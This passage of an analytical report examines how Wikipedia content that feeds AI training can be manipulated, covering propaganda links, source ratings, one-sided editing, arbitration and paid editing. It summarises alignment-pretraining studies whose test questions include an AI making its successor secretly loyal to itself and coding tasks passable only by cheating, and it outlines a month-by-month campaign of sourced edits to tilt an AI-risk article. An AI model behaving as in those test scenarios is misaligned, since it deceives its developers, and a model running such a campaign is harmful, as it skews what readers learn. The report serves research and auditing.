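DFRLab did not identify who added the links, so the counts don't show that the network planted them. Most lead to a site that looks like a local Crimean news service, and an editor writing about Crimea could easily have cited it in good faith. DFRLab sees signs of coordination in the overlap between biographies in different languages. Translation could explain at least some of that overlap, because editors who translate an article often keep its footnotes.

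A sentence that cites the Pravda network isn't necessarily pro-Kremlin. Many of the Ukrainian articles that link to it document Russian military losses and use words such as "invasion" and "war". Deleting every passage with a Pravda link from a training set would remove some of this material along with any propaganda.

Evidence about the network's effect on chatbots is mixed. ISD mentions studies in which leading models repeated the network's narratives up to 33% of the time, but its own research found that popular models rarely cite the network's links. Both could be true, since a model can pick up the same narratives from the Russian outlets that the network copies. Neither finding shows whether the links on Wikipedia affected chatbots.

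### Rating and blocking sources

English Wikipedia's main defence against bad sources is the perennial sources list, which records editors' decisions about websites they repeatedly argue over. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026) counts the web domains in each of the list's categories as of March 2023.

| Rating | What it means for editors | Domains |
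|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normally acceptable | 184 |
| No consensus | Depends on the context | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | Usually avoid, with exceptions | 178 |
| Deprecated | Do not use, with rare exceptions | 125 |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks new links | 569 |

The list seems to work for the sites on it. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, measured how long links to deprecated and blacklisted sites lasted. The median fell from 146 days in the year before a site's listing to 45 days in the year after. The share of articles citing at least one of these sites fell from 0.95% to 0.17%. But 45 days is still long enough for a link to appear in a monthly dump.

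Coverage is the main weakness. D’Ignazi and colleagues found links to 376,566 domains in the articles they collected, across all language editions. The 1,193 domains in the table would be at most about one in 300 of those. Only 12 other languages have a list, and those lists are much shorter. Newly registered sites have no rating.

Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org* describes a newer tool that gives editors information on more than 70,000 websites, including their registration dates and ratings from outside Wikipedia. Registration dates could expose a site made to support one claim, if the tool covers that site.

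Ratings do little against circular sourcing and can make it worse, because they apply to a whole outlet. The BBC deserves a good rating, but that rating made the wrong year for the Casio watch hard to remove. Laundering a claim through a chain of outlets exploits the same weakness if the last outlet is reputable and doesn't check the claim.

Someone therefore has to open the source and check how its author knew the claim. Readers rarely open sources. Baigutanova and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 0.3% of page visitors clicked on a citation. Editors check more often, but they may stop once they see that the source contains the claim. In the Casio case, the source did contain the claim, whereas the machine-written articles that Wiki Education audited often cited real publications that didn't support the text.

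Wikimedia has also tested a prompt that asks people to add a reference as they edit (Neisler, 2024, *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*). The prompt could help honest newcomers, but someone using a citation to make a false claim look supported already has a reference ready.

### Two models that score references

Wikimedia runs two models that score an article's references automatically. The reference-need model looks for claims that lack a footnote, and the reference-risk model estimates how unreliable the cited websites are. Neither model checks whether a source supports the sentence that cites it.

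*Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026) describes the first model. The researchers trained it on 100,000 sentences in five languages from featured articles, which editors have judged to be the best. Sentences with a footnote served as examples of text that needs one, and those without as examples of text that doesn't. The model takes a sentence, its neighbours, the section title and the language as input, and predicts which group the sentence belongs to.

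The article's score is the share of sentences needing a citation that don't have one:

**reference need = U / (C + U)**

C is the number of sentences with a footnote, and U is the number without one that the model classifies as needing one. Lower scores are better, and an article with 20 sentences counted in C and 5 in U scores 5/25, or 0.20.

In a test across ten languages, the model classified 67.6% of sentences correctly, where guessing would get half right. It flagged 74% of the sentences that had footnotes in the original articles, but about a third of the sentences it flagged had no footnote. That is accurate enough to suggest where editors should look, but not to settle whether a particular claim needs a source.

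The model skips sentences that already have a footnote and counts them as properly cited. Adding a false sentence with a laundered citation would therefore improve the score of the article above from 5/25 (0.20) to 5/26 (about 0.19). An edit like Stoner's would make an article look slightly better sourced.

The reference-risk model should be more useful against laundering because it uses data about the websites. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Request to host the Reference Risk Model on LiftWing* lists its inputs. For each domain in each language edition, these include how many pages cite it, how many editors have added it, how long its links last and how many edits they survive. They also include the domain's ratings on the local list, if there is one, and on the English list.

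Wikimedia's descriptions of this model give no accuracy figure. The closest evidence comes from D'Ignazi and colleagues, who built a separate research model on similar principles. It scored about 0.80 in the largest language editions and 0.65 in medium-sized ones, while results in small editions varied. The score averages performance on reliable and unreliable sites, with 1 being perfect classification. The researchers could test the model only on sites that English Wikipedia's editors had already rated, so its accuracy on obscure sites, where editors most need help, is unknown.

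One of the best predictors in that model was how long links to a site last, and Wikimedia's model uses it too. This makes sense on busy pages, where editors tend to remove bad sources, but a bad link on a quiet page may last for years because nobody looks at it. The revert-risk score has the same problem.

Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models* also describes the risk score as a single figure for all the references on a page, so one laundered citation among 200 good ones would probably barely change it.

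### What happens when the footnotes disappear

A Wikipedia reader who doubted Stoner's title could see that its only source was an unfamiliar website. After extraction, a model gets the same confident sentence whether the source was that website or a scholarly history of the game.

Circular sourcing can also repeat an error within the training corpus, which may include the outlets that copied Wikipedia. A model could train on the wrong year for the watch in both Wikipedia and the BBC's article. Nothing in the text would show that one came from the other, and software that removes duplicates wouldn't catch the repetition because the wording differs. On an obscure subject, a few such copies could outnumber the correct accounts.

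Stoner suggests that builders flag recently added text whose only source is a website registered at about the same time. This would catch his own edit and probably few honest ones, but it works only if builders have kept the date of each edit and the cited URL.

The footnotes are still in the dumps, so a builder can keep them. Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues had to modify their conversion software to record where each citation had been, because the model's training depended on it. Wikimedia Enterprise now supplies references as separate records linked to the paragraphs that cite them. When it announced this feature, its bulk files in this format covered only German, English, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, not Russian or Ukrainian, the editions with most of the Pravda links. A builder working in those two languages could request articles individually or extract the footnotes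 from the ordinary dumps.

If the cited web addresses are preserved, a builder could search for the 162 Pravda sites, or for sites that editors blacklisted after the copy was made, and review the passages that cite them. The builder could still leave the footnotes out of the text the model reads. It is unclear whether including them would teach a model to trust well-sourced claims more, and a model that learned to trust any sentence with a footnote would be easier to fool.

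## Persistent one-sided editing within the rules

An article can be one-sided even if every sentence in it is accurate and properly cited. Editors choose what to include, where to put it and what to call it. Someone who favors one side in those choices for years can tilt an article without adding a false claim or insulting anyone. Wikipedia's neutrality rule forbids this, but enforcement deals mostly with editors' behavior and usually leaves their text in place.

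### How a sourced edit tilts an article

Many of the best-documented examples come from articles on Israel and the Palestinians, where each side has closely examined the other's edits. One editor, Iskandar323, made 25,909 edits to articles over nearly twelve years. *The Lone Editor as a Source of Knowledge Bias Concerning Israel* (Lir, 2026), written for an Israeli research institute, examines a selection of them. Lir, a longstanding critic of Wikipedia's coverage of Israel, chose the selection, but anyone can look up the edits.

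The opening section of an article, called the lead, is the part that most people read. In December 2023, Iskandar323 removed two descriptions from the lead of "October 7 attacks", the article on the Hamas-led assault on Israel. One was the Associated Press's phrase "atrocities-filled rampage", and the other was a human rights group's statement that the attack included widespread sexual crimes. An editor might cut either one to save space. Lir argues that the cuts made the lead's picture of the attack much milder.

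Editors can also move material to a page that fewer people read. Three days after the October 7 attack, an editor moved most of the material on antisemitism, human shields and child combatants from the main article on Hamas to a separate article, "Criticism of Hamas". The main article was getting up to almost a million views a day and the new one only thousands, according to *The October 7 Massacre, Hamas and the Bibas Family* (Edelson, 2026), a report for the Israeli news site ynet. The move may still have been routine. Molly White, a researcher and Wikipedia editor, notes that editors often split overlong articles, and that critics mistook one such split, of the article on Bill Clinton, for a deletion.

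Moving text to a less-viewed article affects readers more than it affects training. A dump contains both articles, and page views don't change how often a model trains on each. Deleting the text affects training more, because it is then missing from every later dump of current articles unless someone restores it.

The neutrality rule weighs views by their sources, so an article's balance depends heavily on which sources editors accept. In November 2023, Iskandar323 deleted a passage about the attackers' preparations, including for killing hostages, with the explanation "trimming extraordinary claims from a single source". Lir says the passage had several sources. A patroller could check that, but it would take much longer to check whether an editor is equally strict with claims that help the other side.

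Disputes over a single word can be just as hard to settle. In November 2025, the lead of the article "Gaza genocide" stated as fact that Israel was intentionally destroying the Palestinian people in Gaza. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested saying instead that governments, legal bodies and other organisations disagree about whether this is genocide. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) recounts that editors had already spent a great deal of time weighing the evidence, and that one replied that Wales "is just an editor". Both sides can appeal to the neutrality rule, under which editors should not state seriously contested claims as facts or give a minority view equal standing. Which of these applies depends partly on whether editors give more weight to governments or to scholars.

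Long talk-page arguments favour people with time. In *Palestine-Israel articles 5*, Bri (2024) reports that the talk page of the article on Zionism had 12 "tortuous" threads between June and October 2024. Edelson reports that one account edited the article 543 times, adding about 193,000 characters and removing about 188,000, so much of the content changed but the length hardly did. A one-year freeze on discussing the lead's disputed statement that Zionism achieved its goal through colonisation began in February 2025. The freeze has ended, and the main wording is still there. A freeze saves editors from repeating the same argument every month, but it also protects whichever version was in place when it started.

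### From the talk page to arbitration

Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), by the veteran editor Britta Gustafson, recommends citing the best available sources and escalating a dispute one step at a time. The usual steps are:

1. **Talk page.** The editors who disagree compare sources and look for wording they can all accept.
2. **Request for comment.** Someone asks a specific question and invites other editors to answer it, usually over about 30 days. An experienced editor who took no part then judges what the discussion decided.
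3. **Noticeboard.** Editors ask for outside help on a central page. Some noticeboards deal with sources or neutrality, but the best known, *Administrators' noticeboard/Incidents*, is for urgent incidents and "chronic, intractable behavioral problems".
4. **Topic restrictions.** On subjects that the Arbitration Committee has marked as contentious, administrators can bar someone from the subject or limit what they do there.
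5. **Arbitration.** The committee hears evidence on disputes that nobody else has managed to resolve, and can ban people from a subject or from the whole site.

Editors decide what an article will contain on talk pages and in requests for comment, but the outcome depends on who takes part. Once a dispute reaches the incidents noticeboard or the Arbitration Committee, the question is usually whether somebody misbehaved.

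Bad conduct is much easier to prove than biased content. An administrator can count an editor's reverts or read an insult in a few minutes, while judging whether an article on Zionism reflects the published literature could take weeks and some expertise. There is also a good argument for not letting the Arbitration Committee rule on content, because anyone who won control of it could then rewrite every disputed subject.

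A patient editor can therefore have considerable influence on an article and lose access to it over something else. In 2026, an editor with more than 54,000 edits received a 90-day ban from the topic of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict for conduct on the Zionism talk page, and then an indefinite one, according to JNS's *Wikipedia bans anti-Israel editor from editing articles on Israeli-Palestinian conflict*. Neither ban required anyone to decide whether the Zionism article was fair.

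Enforcement doesn't seem to work very differently for Palestine and Israel than for other topics. In a Signpost review of enforcement requests that administrators closed between 1 January and 16 December 2024, those on Palestine and Israel did not look statistically different from the rest.

### The Holocaust in Poland

The historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued in a 2023 article that a group of editors had distorted Wikipedia's account of the Holocaust in Poland. The Arbitration Committee took up the dispute and banned two of those editors from the subject, with a right to appeal after 12 months.

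In Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia’s Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*, Klein objects that the arbitrators looked only at conduct, such as uncivil language, and ignored the false content that the article had pointed out to them. She sums up their message as "there's no problem with falsifying the past; just be nice about it". She says they did nothing about editors who misrepresented their sources or relied on fringe ones. They also banned an editor who, in her view, had brought in trustworthy scholarship.

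The committee could act on part of this complaint without becoming an editorial board. Anyone who opens a source can see whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and an editor who repeatedly misrepresents sources is behaving badly. The committee treated misrepresentation as misconduct in its 2025 ruling on Israel and Palestine. Deciding which historians are fringe is harder because it requires knowing the field.

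### The 2025 ruling on Israel and Palestine

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had already heard four cases on this conflict. Its *Arbitration/Requests/Case/Palestine-Israel articles 4/Proposed decision* (2019) describes the fourth as being about "behavioral issues". Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025) reports that the committee closed the fifth on 23 January 2025 and banned eight editors from the subject, two of them pro-Israel. The bans were for misconduct and were not a judgment on content, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. The misconduct included repeatedly overriding other people's revisions, closing a debate unilaterally to lock in a change, personal insults and misrepresenting sources.

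The ruling also created a "balanced editing restriction", which comes closer to addressing persistence. According to Bri (2025), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, an editor under this restriction may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30 days to restricted pages on the Arab-Israeli conflict. The count covers articles, drafts and their talk pages. According to Israel National News, administrators can impose the restriction on people who focus disproportionately on the conflict, even if they have broken no conduct rule.

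The restriction limits an editor's dominance without anyone having to judge the text. But because the limit is a proportion, an editor can make 100 edits about the conflict in a month by making 200 elsewhere. Spelling corrections would presumably count toward the 200. The restriction would slow down someone who edits for an hour a day much more than someone who can use software to make the extra edits in a weekend.

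### The text that banned editors leave behind

In the 2025 case, the committee barred Iskandar323 from editing about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. After complaints that the editor had continued the same editing through historical and religious articles, the committee banned the account from the whole site in January 2026, but neither ban removed any text.

The ADL's *Damage Done*, published in October 2026, measured how much of Iskandar323's work remained. According to Edelson, who gives the clearest account of the method, researchers took six prominent articles and found 382 edits by Iskandar323 that they could check. In August 2026, 346 of them (91%) were still in place.

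Lir had published similar figures in May. The table shows them for the same six articles.

| Article | Edits by Iskandar323 | Share still in place |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 205 | 89.8% |
| Gaza war | 87 | 86.2% |
| Hamas | 58 | 89.7% |
| Zionism | 50 | 92.0% |
| Jews | 49 | 85.7% |
| October 7 attacks | 36 | 97.2% |

These add up to 485 edits, about 100 more than the ADL checked, and about 90% of the 485 are still in place. The two counts are close enough that the basic finding is probably right.

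It is less clear that 91% is unusual. Lir's percentages count edits that nobody reverted, and in Joubert's French data about 95% of all revisions were not reverted. If the ADL instead checked whether the editor's wording was still on the page, 91% looks high, since only about 61% of unreverted sentences survived on French Wikipedia. But that 61% includes sentences up to 25 years old. A proper test would compare Iskandar323's edits with other people's edits to the same six articles in the same months.

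Survival also doesn't show that an edit was wrong, as Edelson notes. The surviving edits include two from November 2023 that deleted about 24,400 characters from "Gaza war". They removed forensic findings and testimony about the October 7 attack, including evidence of sexual violence. The deletions could have been distortion, or caution about early reports on a war that was weeks old. Determining which would require checking each deleted claim against later evidence.

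Reviewing all 25,909 of Iskandar323's edits by hand would take about 2,160 hours at five minutes per edit, or roughly a year of full-time work. Reversing them automatically would be quicker, but it would also undo accurate corrections and restore the errors they had fixed.

The ADL's claims about editors who are still active are weaker. It identified 19 accounts, eight from a group it had criticised in 2025 and 11 new ones, and looked at 229 articles that at least two of them had edited. The 11 new accounts had made the most recent edit on about six in ten of these pages. The last person to edit a page may have changed only a comma, so Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), which carries the findings, is wrong to describe the most recent edit as "effectively the page's current text". The report's count of at least 89 reverts defending a sceptical framing on pages about sexual violence on October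 7 is stronger evidence, although it doesn't show which version was more accurate.

The ADL is also a party to this dispute. The Independent reported that Wikipedia editors downgraded it as a source in 2024, after a discussion that Iskandar323 had started. When the committee moved to ban Iskandar323 and other editors from the topic, the ADL (2025) said they had taken part in a bad-faith campaign against its credibility and called on Wikipedia to begin undoing the harm. So when the ADL later counted Iskandar323's work, it was counting the work of one of its main opponents on the site.

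The fullest reply comes from another party, Tech for Palestine, which says in *Israel is Attacking Wikipedia (to manipulate AI)* (2026) that none of the ADL's claims held up when it checked them, and that the ADL did not show that editors had added a single false fact or any antisemitic content. It also rejects the evidence of collusion as meaningless correlations. The ADL had reported that its original group of 30 editors communicated with one another up to 18 times more than comparable groups did. That could be a sign of coordination, but people who argue about the same articles every week also talk to each other a lot.

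Tech for Palestine quotes Klein, the historian who thought the ruling on Poland was too weak, as saying that the ADL's first report contains no evidence that editors repeatedly misrepresented or contradicted peer-reviewed literature. She applied the same standard to the articles on Poland, and it is better than counting surviving edits. But an article can meet this standard by citing its sources accurately and still leave out half of the good scholarship.

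Wikipedia dumps include the disputed text, but it probably changes models' answers less than similar edits on an obscure subject would, because the war in Gaza is among the most heavily covered subjects on the web.

### Recruiting people from outside

Editors can act more decisively when they find evidence of canvassing, because recruiting people is conduct. Canvassing has occurred on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A January 2024 motion on Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard* describes one or more banned editors who had been recruiting people to discussions since at least October 2023 and asking them to make pro-Israel edits on their behalf.

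In April 2025, the committee banned two editors from Wikipedia for misconduct off the site. It had reviewed a 244-page dossier on a Wikipedia channel in Tech for Palestine's group chat, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025). Some editors called the decision slow and "toothless". Tech for Palestine responds that the ADL's own data attributes only 260 edits over eight months to its campaign, none of them to the core articles on the conflict.

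The best-known case is the June 2026 ban on Larry Sanger, who has for years criticised Wikipedia as left-wing. He had been recruiting editors for a planned group called "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity".

Techdirt presents the ban as evidence that the rules work. Gustafson writes that proposing the project was allowed, but recruiting sympathetic outsiders was not, because it tilts the discussion and is hidden from other editors. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reports that Sanger treats the ban as further proof of what is wrong with Wikipedia.

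The canvassing rule seems to cover what he did, and editors have applied it to people with very different politics. But the articles could still be biased, as he complained, even if he was rightly banned for how he tried to change them.

### Politicians' pages during an election

The strongest evidence that the system works under pressure comes from the 2024 US presidential election. Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial governance under pressure*, analyzed revert-risk scores for edits to American politicians' pages and read more than 1,700 of the edits. Editing and revert risk both rose sharply around major political events, especially on Republicans' pages and most of all on Donald Trump's. Editors quickly reverted the edits with high risk scores. Only about 1% of the edits the researchers read, roughly 17, were overt misinformation.

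That is a good result for a site that anyone can edit, during a campaign when many people had reason to manipulate it. But problematic edits with lower risk scores could last for long periods, and the misinformation the researchers found usually involved biased language more than factual errors. Reviewing edits one at a time would also miss an article that became one-sided through many small, defensible changes.

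Attention isn't a complete defence either. Editors watch the Zionism article as closely as almost any page, but the dispute there continues because they disagree about what a neutral version would say. By contrast, Gustafson writes that articles below the top tier don't consistently get much attention, and she lists several where she recently repaired bias, including those on AI regulation and Balkan politicians.

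### Language models as judges of neutrality

A language model could read every edit an account has made, or all 115 pages in the animal welfare campaign, which no volunteer has time to do. It is less certain that the model would judge them well. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 300 passages. Half were text that a Wikipedia editor had marked as biased, and half were editors' neutral rewrites, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

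The best combination of model and instructions classified 64% of the passages correctly, and the average was 58%. Giving the models Wikipedia's full neutrality policy made no significant difference. The models also erred in different directions. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium tended to miss bias. The results of an audit with either model would partly have reflected that model's tendency to over-report or miss bias.

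GPT-4 did better at rewriting. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but it also made many changes they had not, and added more than it removed. Hired raters who compared the versions without knowing who wrote them found GPT-4's more neutral 70% of the time. Neutralising articles this way before training would still be risky, because text can sound neutral and keep its slant, as it mostly did in Graf and colleagues' rephrasing test.

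The three models were old when the study appeared, and current ones are far more capable, so 64% is probably a poor guide to what they can do. The larger limitation is that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested only biased wording, which a reader can often spot without knowing the subject. They did not test whether a model can tell that an article gives a view too much space or leaves out an important fact.

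Testing whether a model can judge an article's neutrality would require articles for which experts agree on the right balance, and they may not agree on the most disputed subjects. Past edits by Wikipedians are a poor standard for scoring the model, because on an article that one side dominates, a model could score well by agreeing with that side. A model trained on the article may also have learned its balance of views. An auditor should therefore give the model the scholarly literature to compare with the article, and ask it to list what is missing before asking whether the article is neutral.

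## Articles about AI as a target for slow change

A model that trains on articles about AI may also learn how people expect systems like itself to behave. Developers have their chatbots answer as an AI assistant, and what a model has learned about AI includes a lot of science fiction and many warnings about machines that deceive their owners. Some researchers worry about "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which a model behaves badly partly because its training text describes AI behaving badly. If that happens, someone who rewrote Wikipedia's articles on AI could affect what a model does as well as what it says.

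Experiments show that a large amount of text about AI can change a model's choices, but they give little reason to think that a few encyclopedia articles would.

### Training on stories about good and bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added invented articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses either well or badly. These additions made up about 1% of training.

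They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
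|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than adding bad ones hurt. After post-training, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary model at that stage.

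These effects are large, but the added documents closely matched the test. For each covered question, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the good choice in a similar situation. They also trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than the work people now give AI agents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a stronger model, similar to its o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, then trained both to reason. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies differed in the expected direction, though by less than in the earlier study. On more realistic tests, such as conversations based on ChatGPT traffic and coding tasks that a model can pass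 only by cheating, neither copy was consistently better. In the chat tests, both copies, including the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI, did at least as well as a copy that had skipped the documents.

Later training can also override the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used an invented job, choosing crews for trading ships. They trained their largest model, with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the cheapest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing just 164 of the examples to favour the cheaper crew cut this to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

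### How little of this an encyclopedia supplies

Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens during the main stage, more than Ai2's entire copy of English Wikipedia and Wikibooks contains. If Wikipedia's ten main articles on AI risk and AI companies contain 100,000 tokens, one pass over them would supply about one token in 59 million in a run the size of Olmo 3's. That share is roughly 600,000 times smaller than the 1% in the experiment. A campaign that rewrote only the lead sections would control a small fraction of those articles' text.

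The articles also differ from Tice and colleagues' documents, which show an AI making a choice, because an encyclopedia mostly reports what researchers think AI might do. Baines and colleagues found that this difference matters. Their documents helped the model follow rules that the worked examples never covered, but helped less when general descriptions replaced demonstrations of those rules.

Someone who edited these articles to change a model's behaviour couldn't be sure which way it would change. A gloomier article might make a model behave worse, have no effect, or make it easier for later training to correct bad behaviour. A campaign could more plausibly change what a chatbot tells people about the dangers of AI, but the model would also be trained on a huge amount of other writing on the subject.

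### Who edits these articles

No published study appears to examine who writes Wikipedia's articles on AI safety, existential risk from AI or the main AI companies. Finding out would take an afternoon with public tools. XTools' *Page History* describes one that shows how many of a page's edits came from registered accounts, how many came from the most active 10% of its editors, and who added the most text. Wikipedia's page-information screen shows the number of watchers for busier articles.

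Wikipedia's *Talk:AI alignment* page documents the history of the article on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In August 2020, an editor called SoerenMind proposed a new article there, disclosing an affiliation with a machine-learning group at Oxford and past work at academic AI safety groups. Other editors suggested revising existing articles instead. SoerenMind posted a draft in January 2021 and asked for criticism before moving it to the live page.

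In February, the editor David Gerard objected that the article relied on many papers that had not been peer-reviewed, which made it seem "puffed-up". SoerenMind removed a good number of them, along with the claims that depended on them, and defended the rest as respected work backed by secondary sources. Later that month, another editor, Rolf H Nelson, asked what others thought of the removal of some material about sceptics. SoerenMind replied that part of it overlapped with a new section and offered to let a third party decide on the rest. The talk page now carries a notice that a contributor may have cited their own work, which Wikipedia allows in moderation.

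SoerenMind announced another major rewrite in June 2022. *Wikipedia as an introduction to the alignment problem* seems to describe the result. This post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI risk, lists six contributors besides its author, including two from the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group. About 20,000 people had read the Wikipedia article in the previous month. The contributors had announced the work on the article's talk page and shared their drafts there.

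Others have called for more such editing. *Closed Limelike Curves's Shortform* urged LessWrong readers to improve Wikipedia and linked to a chat server for discussing edits. Someone replied that this would need considerable care. In August 2025, *Mech interp wiki page and why you should edit Wikipedia* made a similar appeal focused on AI safety. Gerard linked to it from the talk page of the article on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, in a thread headed "Bad sourcing, COI [conflict of interest] editing".

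Advocates have organised edits to these articles, openly in at least one case, the alignment rewrite. No published investigation appears to document covert, organised editing of them by AI companies, advocates or critics. This absence is weak evidence either way, because nobody seems to have looked systematically.

### A dozen edits in a year

Suppose that at the start of the year, the lead of an article on AI risk reads: "Some researchers argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Others consider this speculative." A group then makes twelve sourced edits, about one a month. The table shows five of these edits for each of two possible groups, one that wants readers to take the risk more seriously and one that wants them to take it less seriously.

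| Month | To make the risk look greater | To make it look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| January | Add an expert's warning from a newspaper | Add an expert's dismissal from a newspaper |
| April | Change "some researchers" to "many researchers", citing a survey | Change "researchers" to "proponents", citing a critic |
| July | Shorten the objections to save space | Shorten the warnings to save space |
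| October | Move the objections to a later section | Move the warnings to a later section |
| December | Rewrite the first sentence to match the rest | Rewrite the first sentence to match the rest |

By December, the first group's lead might open with "Hundreds of experts have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction," and the second group's with "The idea that AI could cause human extinction is a hypothesis that critics such as Yann LeCun dispute." Both are defensible, since hundreds of experts did sign a warning in 2023 and LeCun, a prominent computer scientist, is a well-known sceptic.

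Edit filters and ClueBot NG would check each edit within seconds and probably find nothing wrong. Someone watching the page might see the edit within hours or days. The January addition would probably stay, since it is relevant and has a source. The April change might start an argument about how many researchers count as "many", but editors could end up accepting the new word because it has a citation.

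Someone is most likely to object to the direction of the edits in October, because a whole side of the argument disappears from the lead at once. Nelson questioned the removal of the sceptics' material less than three weeks after approving the draft rewrite. If editors couldn't settle the matter on the talk page, a request for comment would take about another month. The participants might restore the removed objections and leave the January, April and July edits alone, since nobody had complained about them. By then, nine or ten monthly dumps would contain a partly altered lead.

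A sockpuppet investigation would help only if one person ran several accounts, and by October Wikipedia would have deleted the technical data from January and April.

Who watches the page also matters. Editors who already think the risk is serious may accept the first column and question the second, and sceptics may do the reverse. Nobody is responsible for comparing the article's lead section in December with the January version.

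### Measuring the drift

An auditor could make that comparison from the article's revision history. Other sites also preserve old leads. P2P Foundation's *Existential Risk from Artificial General Intelligence* copied one that calls the subject "the hypothesis" that progress in AI "could result in" human extinction, and attributes the argument to an "x-risk" school. By late 2026, the Wikipedia article's title no longer included "general". Its lead named LeCun as a sceptic and said that people have hypothesised that progress towards superintelligence "will lead to" extinction or another catastrophe.

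The change from "could" to "will" makes the hypothesis sound more certain, while naming a sceptic makes the disagreement clearer. The auditor therefore needs a way to score the whole lead. One simple method is to take the version live on 1 January each year and ask two people with opposing views to mark every passage as presenting the risk as serious, presenting it as doubtful, or neither. They should not know which year they are reading. If A is the number of words presenting the risk as serious and D the number presenting it as doubtful, then:

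**balance = (A − D) / (A + D)**

A lead with 90 words on one side and 60 on the other scores 0.2. If a year of edits changes this to 120 and 30, the score rises to 0.6, a drift of 0.4. A campaign in the other direction that ended with 60 and 90 would give a drift of −0.4. Word counts are crude because the first sentence matters more than the last, so the auditor should also compare the opening sentences directly.

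To find out who caused the change, the auditor next traces each added or deleted sentence to an account. In the example, editors added 30 words on one side and removed 30 on the other. If one account made most of those changes, the auditor should read its other edits to articles about AI. XTools' ranking by added text would be a poor substitute for this tracing, because it could miss an editor who mainly deleted text.

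The auditor should also count the lead's footnotes each year by type, such as journals, newspapers, company research and forums. Wikipedia's editors sometimes catch weak sourcing. Wikipedia's *Articles for deletion/Inner alignment* (2025) records that in June 2025 an editor proposed deleting the article on inner alignment because its sources included LessWrong, Medium and LinkedIn. The first person to reply wanted to keep it. A careful campaign would cite newspapers and journals, so the auditor should also count how often the footnotes trace back to the same few organisations or experts.

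The auditor can't tell from any of these measurements whether an article drifted because of a campaign or because the world changed. A lead that described AI risk in 2026 exactly as it had in 2020 would be badly out of date. The auditor could compare the drift with changes over the same period in survey articles and textbooks, or in other language editions of Wikipedia, though an editor may have translated the same slant into those editions.

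Experts who improve an article would also look suspicious. The alignment rewrite would probably trigger every warning described here, since a small group reorganised the article, changed its sources and removed some of the sceptics' material. Nelson pointed out on the talk page that Wikipedia encourages experts to contribute and that studying a subject professionally isn't a conflict of interest. Penalising this pattern would drive away some of the people best able to fix the article.

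The talk page helps to distinguish good-faith expert editing from a campaign. SoerenMind disclosed the affiliations, posted drafts before making changes and conceded some points. These are good signs, but a campaign could easily imitate them. Experts acting in good faith may also all share an assumption that people outside their group reject.

A corpus builder can mostly ignore editors' motives and, when an article has drifted a lot, have people who know the literature judge whether the new lead represents it better than the old one did. To check for their own bias, these reviewers can imagine the same edits made for the other side, with equally good sources, and ask whether they would reach the same verdict.

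## Undisclosed paid editing

Wikipedia's terms of use prohibit undisclosed paid editing, even when the text is fair, sourced and would be acceptable from a volunteer. Firms have sold this service since the early 2010s. They are the best-documented precedent for professional seeding, which means trying to influence future models by placing text where developers are likely to collect it for training.

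The known cases show that paid editors can keep favourable wording on Wikipedia for years. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could sell influence over a language model, because the clients were paying to impress human readers.

### What clients buy

Wiki-PR, a Texas firm that advertised a network of established Wikipedia editors and administrators, reportedly charged $500 to $1,000 for each new article. It also charged $50 a month for "page management", according to Vuelio's *Wikipedia threatens PR firm with legal action*. At those prices, writing as many articles as the Pro-Animal Wikipedians edited (115) would have cost $57,500 to $115,000, plus $69,000 a year for page management. A large company or a government could easily afford that, and adding a paragraph to an existing article should cost less than buying a new one.

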